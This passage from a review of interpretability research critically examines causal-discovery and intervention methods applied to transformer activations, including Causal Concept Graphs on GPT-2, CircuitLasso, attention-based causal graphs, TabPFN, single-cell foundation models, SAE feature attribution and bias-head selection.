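*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, March 2026) is the most direct attempt to run causal discovery on a language model's features. The researchers wanted to know which features interact while a model works through a reasoning problem, and in what order. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters.

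They took 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA) and recorded the residual stream at layer 12. Averaging over token positions gave one vector of 1,024 numbers per question. They then trained a 256-feature SAE on these vectors. For each input, the SAE keeps the 13 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. They selected the 64 features that fired most often, which gave a table C for each dataset, with 300 rows and 64 columns.

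To get a graph from the table, they looked for a 64 × 64 matrix W that minimises

‖C − CW‖² + 0.02 ‖W‖₁ + 0.05 h(W).

This is the least-squares approach of NOTEARS, with h as the penalty on loops. Meherab and colleagues call h the DAGMA penalty, but their formula, tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64, is the older one from NOTEARS. They also add h with a fixed weight instead of forcing it to zero, and it ended at about 0.0005 on each dataset. They treat that as zero, but the graphs may still contain loops. Two features that point at each other with weights of 0.15 would also give 0.0005, and they count any weight above 0.01 as an arrow.

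The three graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows. Meherab and colleagues describe the ARC-Challenge graph as flat, the StrategyQA graph as having hubs, and the LogiQA graph as chain-like. They link the chain-like shape to the step-by-step deduction LogiQA requires, but this link is doubtful. Their histogram of prompt lengths shows almost no words for LogiQA, because the dataset keeps the context in separate fields. If GPT-2 didn't receive those fields either, the chain-like graph came from nearly empty prompts.

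### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

Meherab and colleagues invented the Causal Fidelity Score to test whether the arrows are causal. They pick the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows and pair each with a randomly chosen feature. They then set each feature to zero and measure the average change in the features its arrows point to, which they call the "ablation effect". The score is the average ratio of the two effects in a pair, with each ratio capped at 10. A score of 1 is supposed to mean chance.

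| Rule for choosing the 20 features | Name in the study | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the learned graph | Causal Concept Graphs | 5.65 |
| Largest variance | ROME-style tracing | 3.38 |
| Largest activation | SAE-only | 2.48 |
| Random choice | Random | 1.03 |

These are averages over five random seeds and three datasets, and the differences are far too large to be chance (p < 0.0001). But the formula for the effect shows that the ablation never happens in GPT-2. What changes is an entry of CW, the linear model's prediction. For feature j on one question, that prediction is the sum

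c₁W₁ⱼ + c₂W₂ⱼ + … + c₆₄W₆₄ⱼ,

and setting cᵢ to zero removes the single term cᵢWᵢⱼ. Add this up over the questions, average over the arrows leaving feature i, and the effect is

Δᵢ = (total activation of feature i) × (average weight of its outgoing arrows).

C and W are enough to compute both factors without running GPT-2 again, so the score largely repeats information in the learned weights. Features that have arrows score high, and Meherab and colleagues chose their 20 features for having arrows. The rival rules were scored using W even though they didn't use it to choose features.

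A made-up graph can score better than the real one. Suppose 20 of the 64 features each have a few arrows of weight 0.1 to arbitrary targets among the other 44, which have no outgoing arrows. Suppose also that all features have the same total activation. A randomly picked feature then has no outgoing arrows 69% of the time, and each pair with such a pick contributes the maximum of 10. The other pairs contribute 1, so the score is about 7.2, even though the arrows aren't based on any data.

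Meherab and colleagues tested a random graph, which scored close to chance. This is weak evidence, because a graph with evenly spread arrows leaves few features without any, whether or not the arrows are correct. They acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap because randomly chosen features often have no outgoing arrows. They conclude that 5.65 is a lower bound, and suggest drawing the random features only from those with arrows. But if half the random picks had no arrows and every other pair were tied, the score would already be 5.5, so the cap alone could account for nearly the whole result.

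The random baseline also seems inconsistent with the formula. If half the features had no arrows, then in a quarter of random pairs only the first feature would have any. Each of those pairs would contribute 10, so the baseline would be at least 2.5. The reported baseline is 1.032 with a standard deviation of 0.034, and both figures are the same for all three datasets even though the graphs differ. Perhaps the baseline comes from a different calculation.

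Removing the penalty on loops lowered the score to 4.2. Meherab and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But the score is computed only from the fitted model, so the drop can only show that the arrows and their weights were distributed differently.

### Arrows between features of the same layer

Even if the linear model had fitted perfectly, its arrows could not be effects inside GPT-2. Meherab and colleagues don't test this, but it can be inferred from how the features are computed. GPT-2 computes its layer-12 vector, and the SAE then calculates all 256 features from that vector in parallel, so no feature is an input to any other. Setting one of the 64 features in the graph to zero in GPT-2 leaves the other 63 unchanged at that layer, and only later layers can respond. The correct causal graph over these 64 features therefore has no arrows.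 The features vary together because of the prompt and the first 12 layers, or because of the SAE itself.

The SAE itself makes features dependent on each other, because exactly 13 must fire. This too is an inference. If all 256 features fired equally often and otherwise at random, the effect would be tiny, since knowing that one had fired would lower the chance of any other from 5.1% to 4.7%. But when only one of two features can take 13th place, the dependence between them is total, because the SAE keeps the stronger one and sets the weaker one to zero. An algorithm that learns from co-variation can then draw an arrow between the two, even though GPT-2 has no such rule.

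The direction of the arrows is also doubtful, because least-squares fitting tends to point them from low-variance variables to high-variance ones, whatever the true direction.

Meherab and colleagues list several limits of their work. Their model is linear while a transformer isn't, they used a single layer although reasoning probably spans several, and they tested only GPT-2 Medium. Their two main baselines are simplified substitutes for the original methods. The original ROME method corrupts a prompt and restores activations to find where a fact is stored, but their version only ranks features by variance. A bug also invalidated their test of the part of the SAE's training meant to make features less correlated. They recommend treating the graphs as partial evidence. That seems fair for claims about which features predict one another, but the score adds no evidence about what causes what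 in GPT-2.

It would be easy to run a real test by zeroing a feature in GPT-2's residual stream at layer 12, letting the remaining layers recompute, and checking whether the features of a later layer change as a graph across layers predicts.

### Regressing later components on earlier ones

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to learn a graph across layers in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Their method, CircuitLasso, also predicts each recorded activation as a weighted sum of others and penalises the weights so that most become zero, a kind of regression called the Lasso. But it lets only earlier components predict later ones. The architecture supplies the direction of every arrow, so the method needs no penalty on loops, and the scale of the activations can't reverse an arrow.

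Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a benchmark of 16 synthetic cases with known circuits, and on indirect object identification, a standard task in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. They measured accuracy by counting the edge errors in each recovered graph. CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the leading methods based on interventions and ran in a fraction of the time. It needs one forward pass per prompt, while the best competing method needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

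This is the best evidence so far that recordings can recover a circuit. But Yin and colleagues call the result a dependency skeleton, a map of which components influence which others, and don't claim to measure the effect along each edge. They also don't rely on the theorems that guarantee correct graphs, because their conditions hold only approximately in a transformer. The activations are deterministic, so the apparent noise in the regression is the error from fitting a straight line to a curve.

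The toy network from earlier shows how this can go wrong. Components A and B both copy the input bit, and the output is Y = B. A regression of Y on A and B with weights a and b has the same error whenever a + b is the same, and the same penalty for any split between them, so it can't identify which component affects Y. If A writes its copy at ten times the size, a weight of 0.1 on A predicts Y as well as a weight of 1 on B, at a tenth of the penalty. The regression then selects A, which has no effect on the output. Rescaling the columns first only restores the tie. The benchmark results suggest that such close copies were uncommon in the networks tested, but a network with many redundant components would be a harder case.

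Yin and colleagues argue that the penalty makes their map conservative because it removes weak dependencies, including those caused by parents missing from the table. This protects against weak hidden confounders, but a strong one produces a strong dependency that the penalty does not remove.

They then apply the method to SAE features, regressing the features of each layer on those of an earlier one. This avoids the main flaw of Causal Concept Graphs, since a feature at layer 12 can affect one at layer 13. In a case study on CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, they trace paths of readable features through the layers towards the model's classification. Nobody knows the true graph over such features, so the case study shows that the learned graph is readable, but not that it is correct. In a separate test, they use the learned graphs to help a classifier handle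 data from a new domain, and match the accuracy of existing methods with much less computation.

### How little has been tried

Few studies run a standard causal discovery algorithm on a network's components. Yin and colleagues describe continuous causal discovery, the family that includes NOTEARS, as "largely unexplored" in circuit research. Their own method borrows the form of this approach but does not search for edge directions.

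*A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, a page in an online collection of methods for checking interpretability claims, proposes the full experiment, which would run both algorithms on the activations of heads and MLP layers and count how many edges differ from a known circuit. The page reports no results, and its PC script is only a stub. The example command for NOTEARS uses 40 prompts, while GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLP layers. Without its penalty, a regression on all of them could therefore fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways.

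The same collection is inconsistent about what counts as success. A13 treats a learned graph as a hypothesis that still needs activation patching, while *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery* counts a match with a proposed circuit as "observational confirmation" of its connections. A13's reading is safer, because C09 itself acknowledges that an edge may be merely predictive. C09 also lists as an advantage that NOTEARS needs no knowledge of the architecture, but in a transformer this means discarding the layer order, which is the only part of the graph's structure that is certain.

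A related approach does not use activations. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) prompt a language model to list the concepts that distinguish the classes in a task, then to mark those concepts in each text. For a diagnosis task, one concept might be sensitivity to light, and the model records whether it counts as evidence for migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Because the original texts cover few of the possible combinations of concepts, the researchers have the model rewrite each text in a chain of small steps. They keep a rewrite only if the intended concept changes and at most one or two others do. A causal discovery algorithm that permits loops then draws a graph from the concepts to the model's prediction.

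The rewriting is a clever way to make up for the shortage of varied data, and one that few sciences could use. But the graph's nodes are the model's answers to separate questions about the text, and the forward pass that produced the diagnosis may have used other variables. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also require in advance that the text affect the prediction only through the concepts, so the graph isn't evidence that it does. They check the graph mainly by testing whether a node's parents predict the node better than other concepts do, which is a test of association.

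### A graph of the input or a graph of the network

Attention weights somewhat resemble a causal graph, because a head has a number for how much information it moves between each pair of tokens. If a large weight is treated as an arrow between two words, or two columns of a table, that arrow could describe a causal relationship either in the world or inside the network.

The barometer needle in the earlier example predicts storms without causing them. If a network is trained to forecast storms from the needle's reading alone, however, the reading does cause the network's forecast, because changing the reading changes the forecast. A method that finds an arrow from reading to forecast is correct about the network, but it would be wrong to draw an arrow from needle to storm in a causal graph of the weather.

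### Attention as a structural equation model

In 2023, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, proposed a way to get from attention weights to a causal graph over the tokens of a single input. They begin with a linear causal model,

X = GX + ΛU,

in which G holds the strength of each arrow, U is independent noise, and Λ scales the noise. Solving for X gives

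X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU.

Each entry of the matrix (I − G)⁻¹ is the sum of the effects along all directed paths from one variable to another. So X is this matrix of total effects multiplied by a set of independent inputs.

The output of an attention head has a similar form, Z = AV, where A contains the attention weights and V contains a value vector for each token, the information the head can move. Rohekar and colleagues match A to (I − G)⁻¹Λ and the values to the noise. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of the outputs is AAᵀ, which can be computed from one forward pass.

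The rest of the method is ordinary causal discovery. AAᵀ gives a correlation ρ for each pair of tokens. From these come partial correlations, which measure whether two tokens remain related when a third is held fixed. For tokens 1 and 3 given token 2, the partial correlation is zero exactly when ρ₁₃ = ρ₁₂ρ₂₃. A constraint-based algorithm uses these values to test for independence, deletes the edges between tokens it finds independent, and orients the remaining edges where it can. Like FCI, it allows for hidden common causes. Rohekar and colleagues use only the last attention layer and treat the earlier layers as preparing its inputs.

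A small example shows what such a graph means. Take a head that spreads its attention evenly over each token and those before it.

| Output at | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The correlations from AAᵀ are 0.71 for tokens 1 and 2, 0.82 for tokens 2 and 3, and 0.58 for tokens 1 and 3. Since 0.71 × 0.82 is 0.58, tokens 1 and 3 are independent given token 2, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them and returns the chain 1 – 2 – 3. This chain is wrong as a diagram of the head, which computes all three outputs in parallel. The output at token 3 takes a third of its content directly from token 1 and nothing from the output at token 2. The chain also shows little about the sentence, because a head that spreads its attention evenly produces the same chain for any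 three words.

Rohekar and colleagues present their graph as a graph of the process that produced the input, not of the attention head's wiring. They prove, under strict conditions, that the true graph is among those the algorithm does not rule out. A causal model must have generated every sequence in the training data, each token must be recoverable from its output vector, and faithfulness must hold. They expect errors wherever the transformer predicts badly. They also cite the central limit theorem to support the claim that values are uncorrelated across tokens, but the theorem concerns the shape of a distribution and doesn't by itself imply a lack of correlation. Two occurrences of the same word, for instance, can have very similar value vectors.

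It is also unclear what the true causal graph of a film review would be. Rohekar and colleagues say that where the graph has no causal meaning, one can still use it to reason about which tokens are conditionally independent.

Their experiments support a more practical use of the graphs, which is to search for a small set of words that changes a prediction when masked. On film reviews classified by BERT, an early transformer from Google, their method needed 3.5 words on average for reviews of 60 tokens. Two methods that search by raw attention weights needed 6.4 and 13.1. In one negative review, their method chose "bad" and "but", while the others chose "bad" together with "cinema" or "pizza". The gain was smaller on film recommendations, where about a quarter of the explanations were shorter than the simplest baseline's and a tenth were longer. Masking is an intervention on the input, so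 these results show that the chosen words affect the prediction, but they don't test whether the arrows between the words are correct.

### Forecasting models

Causal graphs make more sense for time series, where the same variables recur at every step and causes come before effects. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, train a transformer to predict the next values of several series from their recent past. They then measure how sensitive each prediction is to each past value. Their theorem states that variable j, ℓ steps ago, is a direct cause of variable i now exactly when

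E[(∂ log p(Xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)²] > 0.

In words, a small change to that past value alone changes the predicted distribution. Suppose yesterday's advertising raises today's sales, and a shop that advertises one day tends to advertise the next. Advertising from two days ago then also predicts today's sales, but changing it doesn't change a well-fitted forecast that already accounts for yesterday's advertising.

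The theorem needs four assumptions. No hidden variable may create a false dependence between a series and something that isn't its cause, nothing may act within a single time step, the window must be long enough to include every cause, and faithfulness must hold. In the theorem's setting, each series also has its own independent noise, which the components of a network lack.

In simulations, the method matched or outperformed established algorithms, especially with nonlinear relationships, long delays and many variables, and it improved with more data. On simple linear data, the established algorithms could do well with fewer examples. Hidden variables led the transformer to add false links. For example, if an unrecorded holiday raises advertising one day and sales the next, the transformer will use advertising to forecast sales even if advertising has no effect on them. Applying a second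 algorithm, which allows for hidden causes, to the transformer's graph corrected much of the error.

Wang and colleagues note that their theorem holds for any model that fits the distribution, not just the transformers in the paper's title. The graph is therefore a property of the data, and the transformer is a flexible tool for estimating it. They take the graph from gradients, having found that attention weights in deep transformers contain little information about it. Attention was much more accurate in one-layer transformers. They attribute this to each layer mixing information between positions, so that by the later layers a token's vector no longer represents that token alone. This mixing is a problem for any method that depends on the last layer's attention, although they tested raw attention weights and not the partial correlations that Rohekar and colleagues use.

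### What a table-reading transformer has learned

TabPFN is a transformer that takes a whole table as input and predicts the missing entries in one column. It is trained on synthetic tables generated from structural causal models, so it might have learned something about causes. Researchers can test this by generating new tables from known causal graphs.

In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, Swelam and colleagues (2025) froze TabPFN and trained a decoder network to turn its internal vectors into a causal graph of the table's columns. The decoder beat several classical algorithms and came close to AVICI, a network trained specifically for causal discovery. Vectors from the middle layers worked best. Accuracy fell when they replaced TabPFN's weights with random ones, so some of the information comes from TabPFN's training. But part of the causal discovery probably happens in the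 decoder, which had 3.6 million trainable parameters and learned from 100,000 batches of tables with known graphs. The decoder's design affected the results about as strongly as TabPFN's weights did.

In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) later examined TabPFN's attention without training a large decoder. They generated 300 linear and 300 nonlinear causal models, each with 5 to 12 variables, and had TabPFN predict a target variable. They then checked whether the target's token attended more to the target's direct causes than to other variables. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen direct cause gets more attention than a randomly chosen variable that isn't one, so guessing would score 0.5.

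In the first four layers, attention was mostly a poor predictor of which variables were the target's parents. At the next layer, the AUROC rose to 0.65 for categorical targets and 0.91 for numerical ones, and by layer 10 it reached 0.94 and 0.98. By layer 8, a direct parent received about three times as much attention as any other variable, and indirect causes received no more than unrelated variables. Parents received equal attention whether they raised or lowered the target.

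The experiment doesn't test whether TabPFN can tell causes from effects, because the target was always the last variable in the causal order and so had no effects. Once the direct causes of such a variable are known, nothing else helps predict it. A network that had learned only to attend to the best predictors would therefore get the same score. If the target were a disease with symptoms in the table, the symptoms would also be useful predictors, and one could see whether TabPFN treats them differently from causes.

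The evidence is much weaker for arrows between the other variables. Single heads scored near chance, with average AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.52. A classifier that combined all six heads of a layer scored between 0.60 and 0.68.

Li and colleagues also added a bias that pushed the target's attention towards its true causes. In 144 simulated systems where the test data had shifted, this raised the AUROC of TabPFN's predictions by 0.011 on average, while using a random graph instead gave no such gain. So the target's attention affects the prediction, but the benefit is small and mostly disappeared on hospital data.

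A perfect AUROC here would recover the table's graph but would not explain how TabPFN finds it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies that question in a later version, TabPFN-2.5, by patching and ablating its attention heads. The unknown graph in this work is the network's own, with heads as nodes. On both synthetic datasets, ablating one head had a far larger effect than ablating any other, although the layer where the effect peaked differed between the tasks.

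### Attention between genes

Biologists want to map gene regulation directly from the attention weights of models such as Geneformer and scGPT. These models are transformers trained on the gene activity of millions of single cells, with genes in place of words. The approach would work if a large attention weight between two genes meant that one regulates the other. Later studies have used attention this way, often without checking that assumption.

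*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) checked the attention links between genes against experiments in which biologists had turned single genes down or up and recorded which other genes responded. For each experiment, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention link to the altered gene, and then by plain correlation. He also tried a ranking that ignores the altered gene and uses each candidate's average activity, its variance, and how often it goes undetected. The table gives each ranking's AUROC for finding the genes that responded.

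| Cells and experiment | Attention | Correlation | Three facts about the candidate gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 (leukaemia line), gene turned down | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.895 |
| K562, gene turned up | 0.55 | 0.65 | |
| RPE1 (retinal line), gene turned down | 0.747 | 0.658 | 0.942 |

In the main experiment, attention was no better than correlation. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and it is easier to identify those genes than to work out which gene affects which. Variance alone reached an AUROC of 0.881. Adding attention to the three single-gene measures changed the AUROC by −0.0004 in K562 cells and by +0.0001 in RPE1 cells. So even where attention clearly beat correlation, it did so because it was a better proxy for properties of single genes.

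Attention does contain some biological information. Early layers reflected which proteins bind to each other, and late layers matched a database of known regulators. But Kendiukhov found that this structure doesn't help predict the effects of altering a gene. He also notes that the experiments include indirect effects, so they aren't a perfect test of direct regulation, and that there is no known case he could use to confirm that his tests would detect real regulatory links in this kind of data.

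He then ablated the attention heads that best matched the database. Removing the top 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads did not significantly lower the AUROC (0.701), but removing 20 random heads did (0.697). He concludes that the "regulatory" heads have no special causal role.

The ablation evidence is weaker than it looks. The AUROC without ablation, 0.704, comes from attention at layer 13. Ablating every head in layer 14 left it at exactly 0.704, and so did removing the MLPs of layers 13 to 15. If he also measured the ablated runs at layer 13, as the matching figures suggest, those interventions could not have changed the result, because they act downstream of the attention being measured. Many of the heads that match the database best are probably in late layers too, which would explain why ablating random heads from across the network seemed to matter more. The comparison with single-gene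 facts doesn't depend on these ablations and is the better reason to doubt that attention maps gene regulation.

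## Confounding: when a component's activity predicts the output without affecting it

In the toy network, the prompt sets both component A's activity and the output, so A predicts the output perfectly without affecting it. Real networks contain many such components, and ranking components by how well they predict a behaviour does not separate these from the components that produce it. The unknown graph here is a small piece of a circuit that shows whether a given component or feature affects the output, and by how much.

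Two averages express the difference:

- E[Y | A = a] is the average output over the prompts on which A happens to equal a.
- E[Y | do(A = a)] is the average output over all prompts when someone sets A to a.

For A in the toy network, the first average is 1 when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0, while the second is 1/2 for both values of a.

### Back-door adjustment

Sometimes the second average can be calculated from recorded data alone. A back-door path is a path between A and Y that begins with an arrow into A, such as A ← u → B → Y. If a set of variables Z blocks every back-door path and contains nothing downstream of A, then

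E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σ_z E[Y | A = a, Z = z] P(Z = z).

In words, compare cases that have the same Z, then weight each result by how common that value of Z is overall.

In the invented drug trial from earlier, Z is resistance to the disease, which a quarter of the patients have. Treated patients all survive if they are resistant and all die if they are not. Among untreated patients, 70% of the resistant and 30% of the others survive. The formula gives 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 0% = 25% survival if everyone takes the drug, and 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% if nobody does, so the drug lowers survival even though the raw survival rate was higher among treated patients.

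### Why adjustment is awkward in a network

Researchers can record everything that feeds into A in a network, but this formula doesn't work if they use all of it as Z. Those inputs fully determine A, so once they are fixed, A has only one value and researchers can't compare outputs across different values of A.

To find E[Y | do(A = 1)] in the toy network by adjusting for u, we would need the average output on prompts where u = 0 and A = 1, but no such prompt exists. Adjustment requires every value of the treatment to occur with every value of the confounder, a condition statisticians call positivity, or overlap. The drug trial met this condition because some resistant patients went untreated and some of the others took the drug.

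Adjusting for less, such as the topic and length of the prompt, still lets A vary somewhat. But that variation comes from upstream activations that also reach the output through the residual stream, bypassing A. The adjusted estimate is right only if those other routes don't affect the output, which recordings can't establish. A regression can still produce an estimate by extending a straight line to combinations that never occur, but that estimate depends on the line being right where there is no data.

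An intervention creates the missing cases. The experimenter runs a prompt with u = 0, overwrites A with 1, and records the output. Setting A to 1 on every prompt and averaging the outputs gives E[Y | do(A = 1)] directly, so the experimenter doesn't have to list the confounders first.

### A feature's score and its effect

Researchers often choose SAE features by how closely their activity follows a behaviour, then try to change that behaviour by ablating the features or steering with them (adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations). Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show how this can fail. Google's Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the feature that an importance score ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd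 raised it to 0.403, with an edit only a quarter of the size. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration.

The quantity they propose to measure instead is the attribution of an intervention. Let H be the activations and F(H) the output, here the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations, and its attribution is

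α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

The gradient ∇F measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, so α is the average effect the edit would have if the output changed linearly with the activations. Calculating α takes one backward pass per prompt. Attribution patching, a method for finding circuits, uses the same calculation.

Guo and colleagues prove that recordings do not in general determine α. The toy network is enough to see why. For any number t, the function

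F(A, B) = B + t(A − B)

fits every recorded prompt perfectly, because A and B always agree. But raising A by 1 changes the output by t, which could be any number, positive or negative.

In the general proof, the average edit points at least partly outside the directions in which the recorded activations vary. The same recordings are then compatible with every value of α, so no correlation, rank test or fitted slope can determine even its sign. The proof allows F to be any function in a class that is closed under adding linear functions. But a researcher who has the network's weights can compute the gradient, because the weights determine F.

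In the experiments, more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the recorded directions. Almost any edit would have lain mostly outside them, because Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. Eleven points span at most ten directions, while the activation at one token position has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions in these models. A larger and more varied set of prompts could cover many more directions.

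### Three sources of error in a probe

Even with full coverage, a probe can predict the wrong effect. A probe is a simple model that predicts something from activations, and here it is a straight line from a feature's strength to the output. Its slope times the average edit gives a predicted change, ρ. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

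ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

They give a small example of each.

| Term | Source of the error | Example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The output curves, so the line's slope differs from the average gradient | The activation is −1 or 1, the output is its cube, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Another activation varies together with the one in the probe | Two activations are always equal, the output copies the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
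| Edit-gradient covariance | The edit's size and the output's sensitivity vary together across prompts | The activation is 0 or 2, the output is its square divided by 4, and the edit sets the activation to 0 | −1/2 | −1 |

The omitted-variable example is the toy network again, and it is the only one of the three that involves confounding in the usual sense.

The last example also shows a weakness of attribution. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so the true average effect is −1/2. The probe happens to be right, but the gradient is off by a factor of two because it applies the output's sensitivity at an activation of 2 to the whole drop from 2 to 0. Attribution is exact only for very small edits, so researchers have to compare it with real interventions.

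### Results on four models

Guo and colleagues made that comparison on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers.

They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which is a partial adjustment of the kind described above. Without it, differences in answer and length would have accounted for 63–82% of a typical probe's slope.

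Within these groups, a feature's attribution was typically 3–5% as large as its probe's slope. For features chosen for their steep slopes, steering typically had an effect 130 to 400 times smaller than the slope predicted. Attribution matched the steering results almost perfectly, but the steering steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. A close match is expected for such small steps because attribution is based on a gradient.

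Larger steps are a harder test. Guo and colleagues took the features chosen by the importance score and shifted each one by its highest recorded activation. Attribution had the right sign in 95–98% of cases, compared with 65–83% for the slope. When they shifted the features five times as far, the real effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in most cases.

Guo and colleagues also ablated single features. Where this changed the output, gradient predictions had the right sign in 91–97% of cases and probe predictions in only 17–35%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. One reason is that a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign, and the probe uses only the last token position. If a feature never fires there, the probe predicts no change, whatever the feature does earlier in the prompt. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, this accounts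 for nearly all of the roughly 30% of cases in which the probe predicted essentially no change but the attribution was not negligible.

Where neither prediction was negligible, the probe and the gradient agreed on the sign in 217 of 331 cases, or about two thirds. Probes that average over token positions avoid most of the zeros but still overstate the effects overall. There is therefore much stronger evidence that probes get the size of an effect wrong than that they get its direction wrong.

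Attribution was also better for choosing features. It ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons, while the importance score did so in 3 and the slope in 1. For ablating whole sets of features, it beat the importance score on three of the four models but lost on Gemma-2-2B. Scores from recordings are still a reasonable way to make a shortlist.

The effect of a feature also depends on the type of intervention. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial network whose true features were known, and counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction. In a well-trained SAE, for 2 of the 22 recovered features, the matching SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present, so ablating it did nothing. In a poorly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of 22. Some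 of these SAE features still had strong, specific effects when Bal steered with them.

### When the prompts differ in several ways

Activation patching removes the confounding between a component and the output, but a badly matched pair of prompts introduces another kind. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a head carries the name of a city. One prompt mentions Paris in a short statement, and the other mentions Rome in a long question. Patching the head's activation from the second prompt into the first changes the output. This shows that the head has an effect, but the researcher can't tell whether the effect comes from the difference in city, length or sentence form. Using prompts that differ only in the city avoids this problem.

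DiffHeads (Han et al., 2026), a method for finding "bias heads", has this problem on a larger scale. It asks a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, using one prompt that requests a direct answer and another that tells the model to think step by step. A response counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines or hedges. DiffHeads scores each head by how strongly its output points along a reference direction during the response, then ablates the heads that score high on unfair responses but not on fair ones.

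*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) repeated this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Direct answers were unfair about 80% of the time and step-by-step answers about 20%. Direct answers were also much shorter, so the heads' fairness scores might reflect length. To check, Alam scored the heads again by comparing long responses with short ones, ignoring fairness. These scores correlated with the fairness scores at −0.95 on Qwen and −0.77 on Llama, and four more correlational checks also supported the length explanation.

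To separate length from fairness, Alam then asked a model the same 60 questions under four prompts: the original two, one asking for a detailed explanation, and one asking for a single short sentence. This produced the long unfair responses and short fair ones that the original data lacked. The ten selected heads stayed the same throughout.

| Prompt | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with the "unfair" label |
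|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Step by step | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | 0.73 |

If the heads tracked length, the first column should be consistently negative. In the last row, length explained only 1% of the variation in scores. Alam considers this decisive, but those responses averaged ten tokens and varied little in length, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison between prompts is more convincing. With other factors held fixed, the short-sentence prompt (about 10 tokens per response) and the step-by-step prompt (about 384) both raised the score, while the detailed-explanation prompt (about 165) lowered it. A head that only tracked length would not produce that order.

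The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in scores, compared with 43% for length alone and 27% for the fairness label alone. But the prompts differ in wording, format and the position of the instruction, so it is unclear which of these matters.

The label's correlation is positive under all four prompts, but this doesn't establish that the heads track bias. The labelling software marks a response unfair only if it detects a group's name. Under the short-sentence prompt, the unfair label matched the presence of such a name in 59 of 60 responses. A head that responds to the word "women" would therefore produce nearly the same correlation.

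Alam also ablated the selected heads on 80 new questions, with two controls. The first was ten random sets of heads from the same layers. On Qwen, ablating these sets gave unfairness rates from 64% to 100%, compared with 76% without ablation, so a single random set would have been too unreliable for comparison. The second was the opposite selection, heads that score high on fair responses but not on unfair ones. Ablating these turned 21 responses from fair to unfair across the two models and none from unfair to fair. This showed that the experiment could detect an effect, whereas Kendiukhov's ablations of "regulatory" heads had no such check.

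None of the sets of heads the method selected made the model fairer. One set on Llama appeared to lower the unfairness rate by 13 percentage points, but it also left 31% of the responses impossible to classify. Alam selected heads using 60 questions, where the original study used 2,516, and ran compressed versions of the models. The original method might therefore do better at full scale, though it still would not separate bias from the group names.

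### Attempts to correct for hidden confounders

Some methods for selecting heads try to address confounding explicitly. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study why one misleading sentence can override a correct diagnosis in medical models that answer questions about images. They suppose that a hidden confounder, such as ambiguity in the image, affects both a head's activation and the answer. To deal with this, they use pairs of prompts with the same image and question, only one of which contains the misleading sentence. They patch activations from the clean run into the misled run, and prove that this blocks the back-door paths.

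The proof relies only on the fact that overwriting an activation cuts the arrows into it, so it works for any replacement value, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The matched pair helps link the change in the answer to the misleading sentence, rather than to some other difference between the prompts. This assumes that the sentence is the only difference that matters. If the clean prompt omits it, the prompts also differ in length. Replacing it with a sentence of the same form that supports the right answer would make a closer match. The confounder also isn't really hidden, since an ambiguous image is part of the input.

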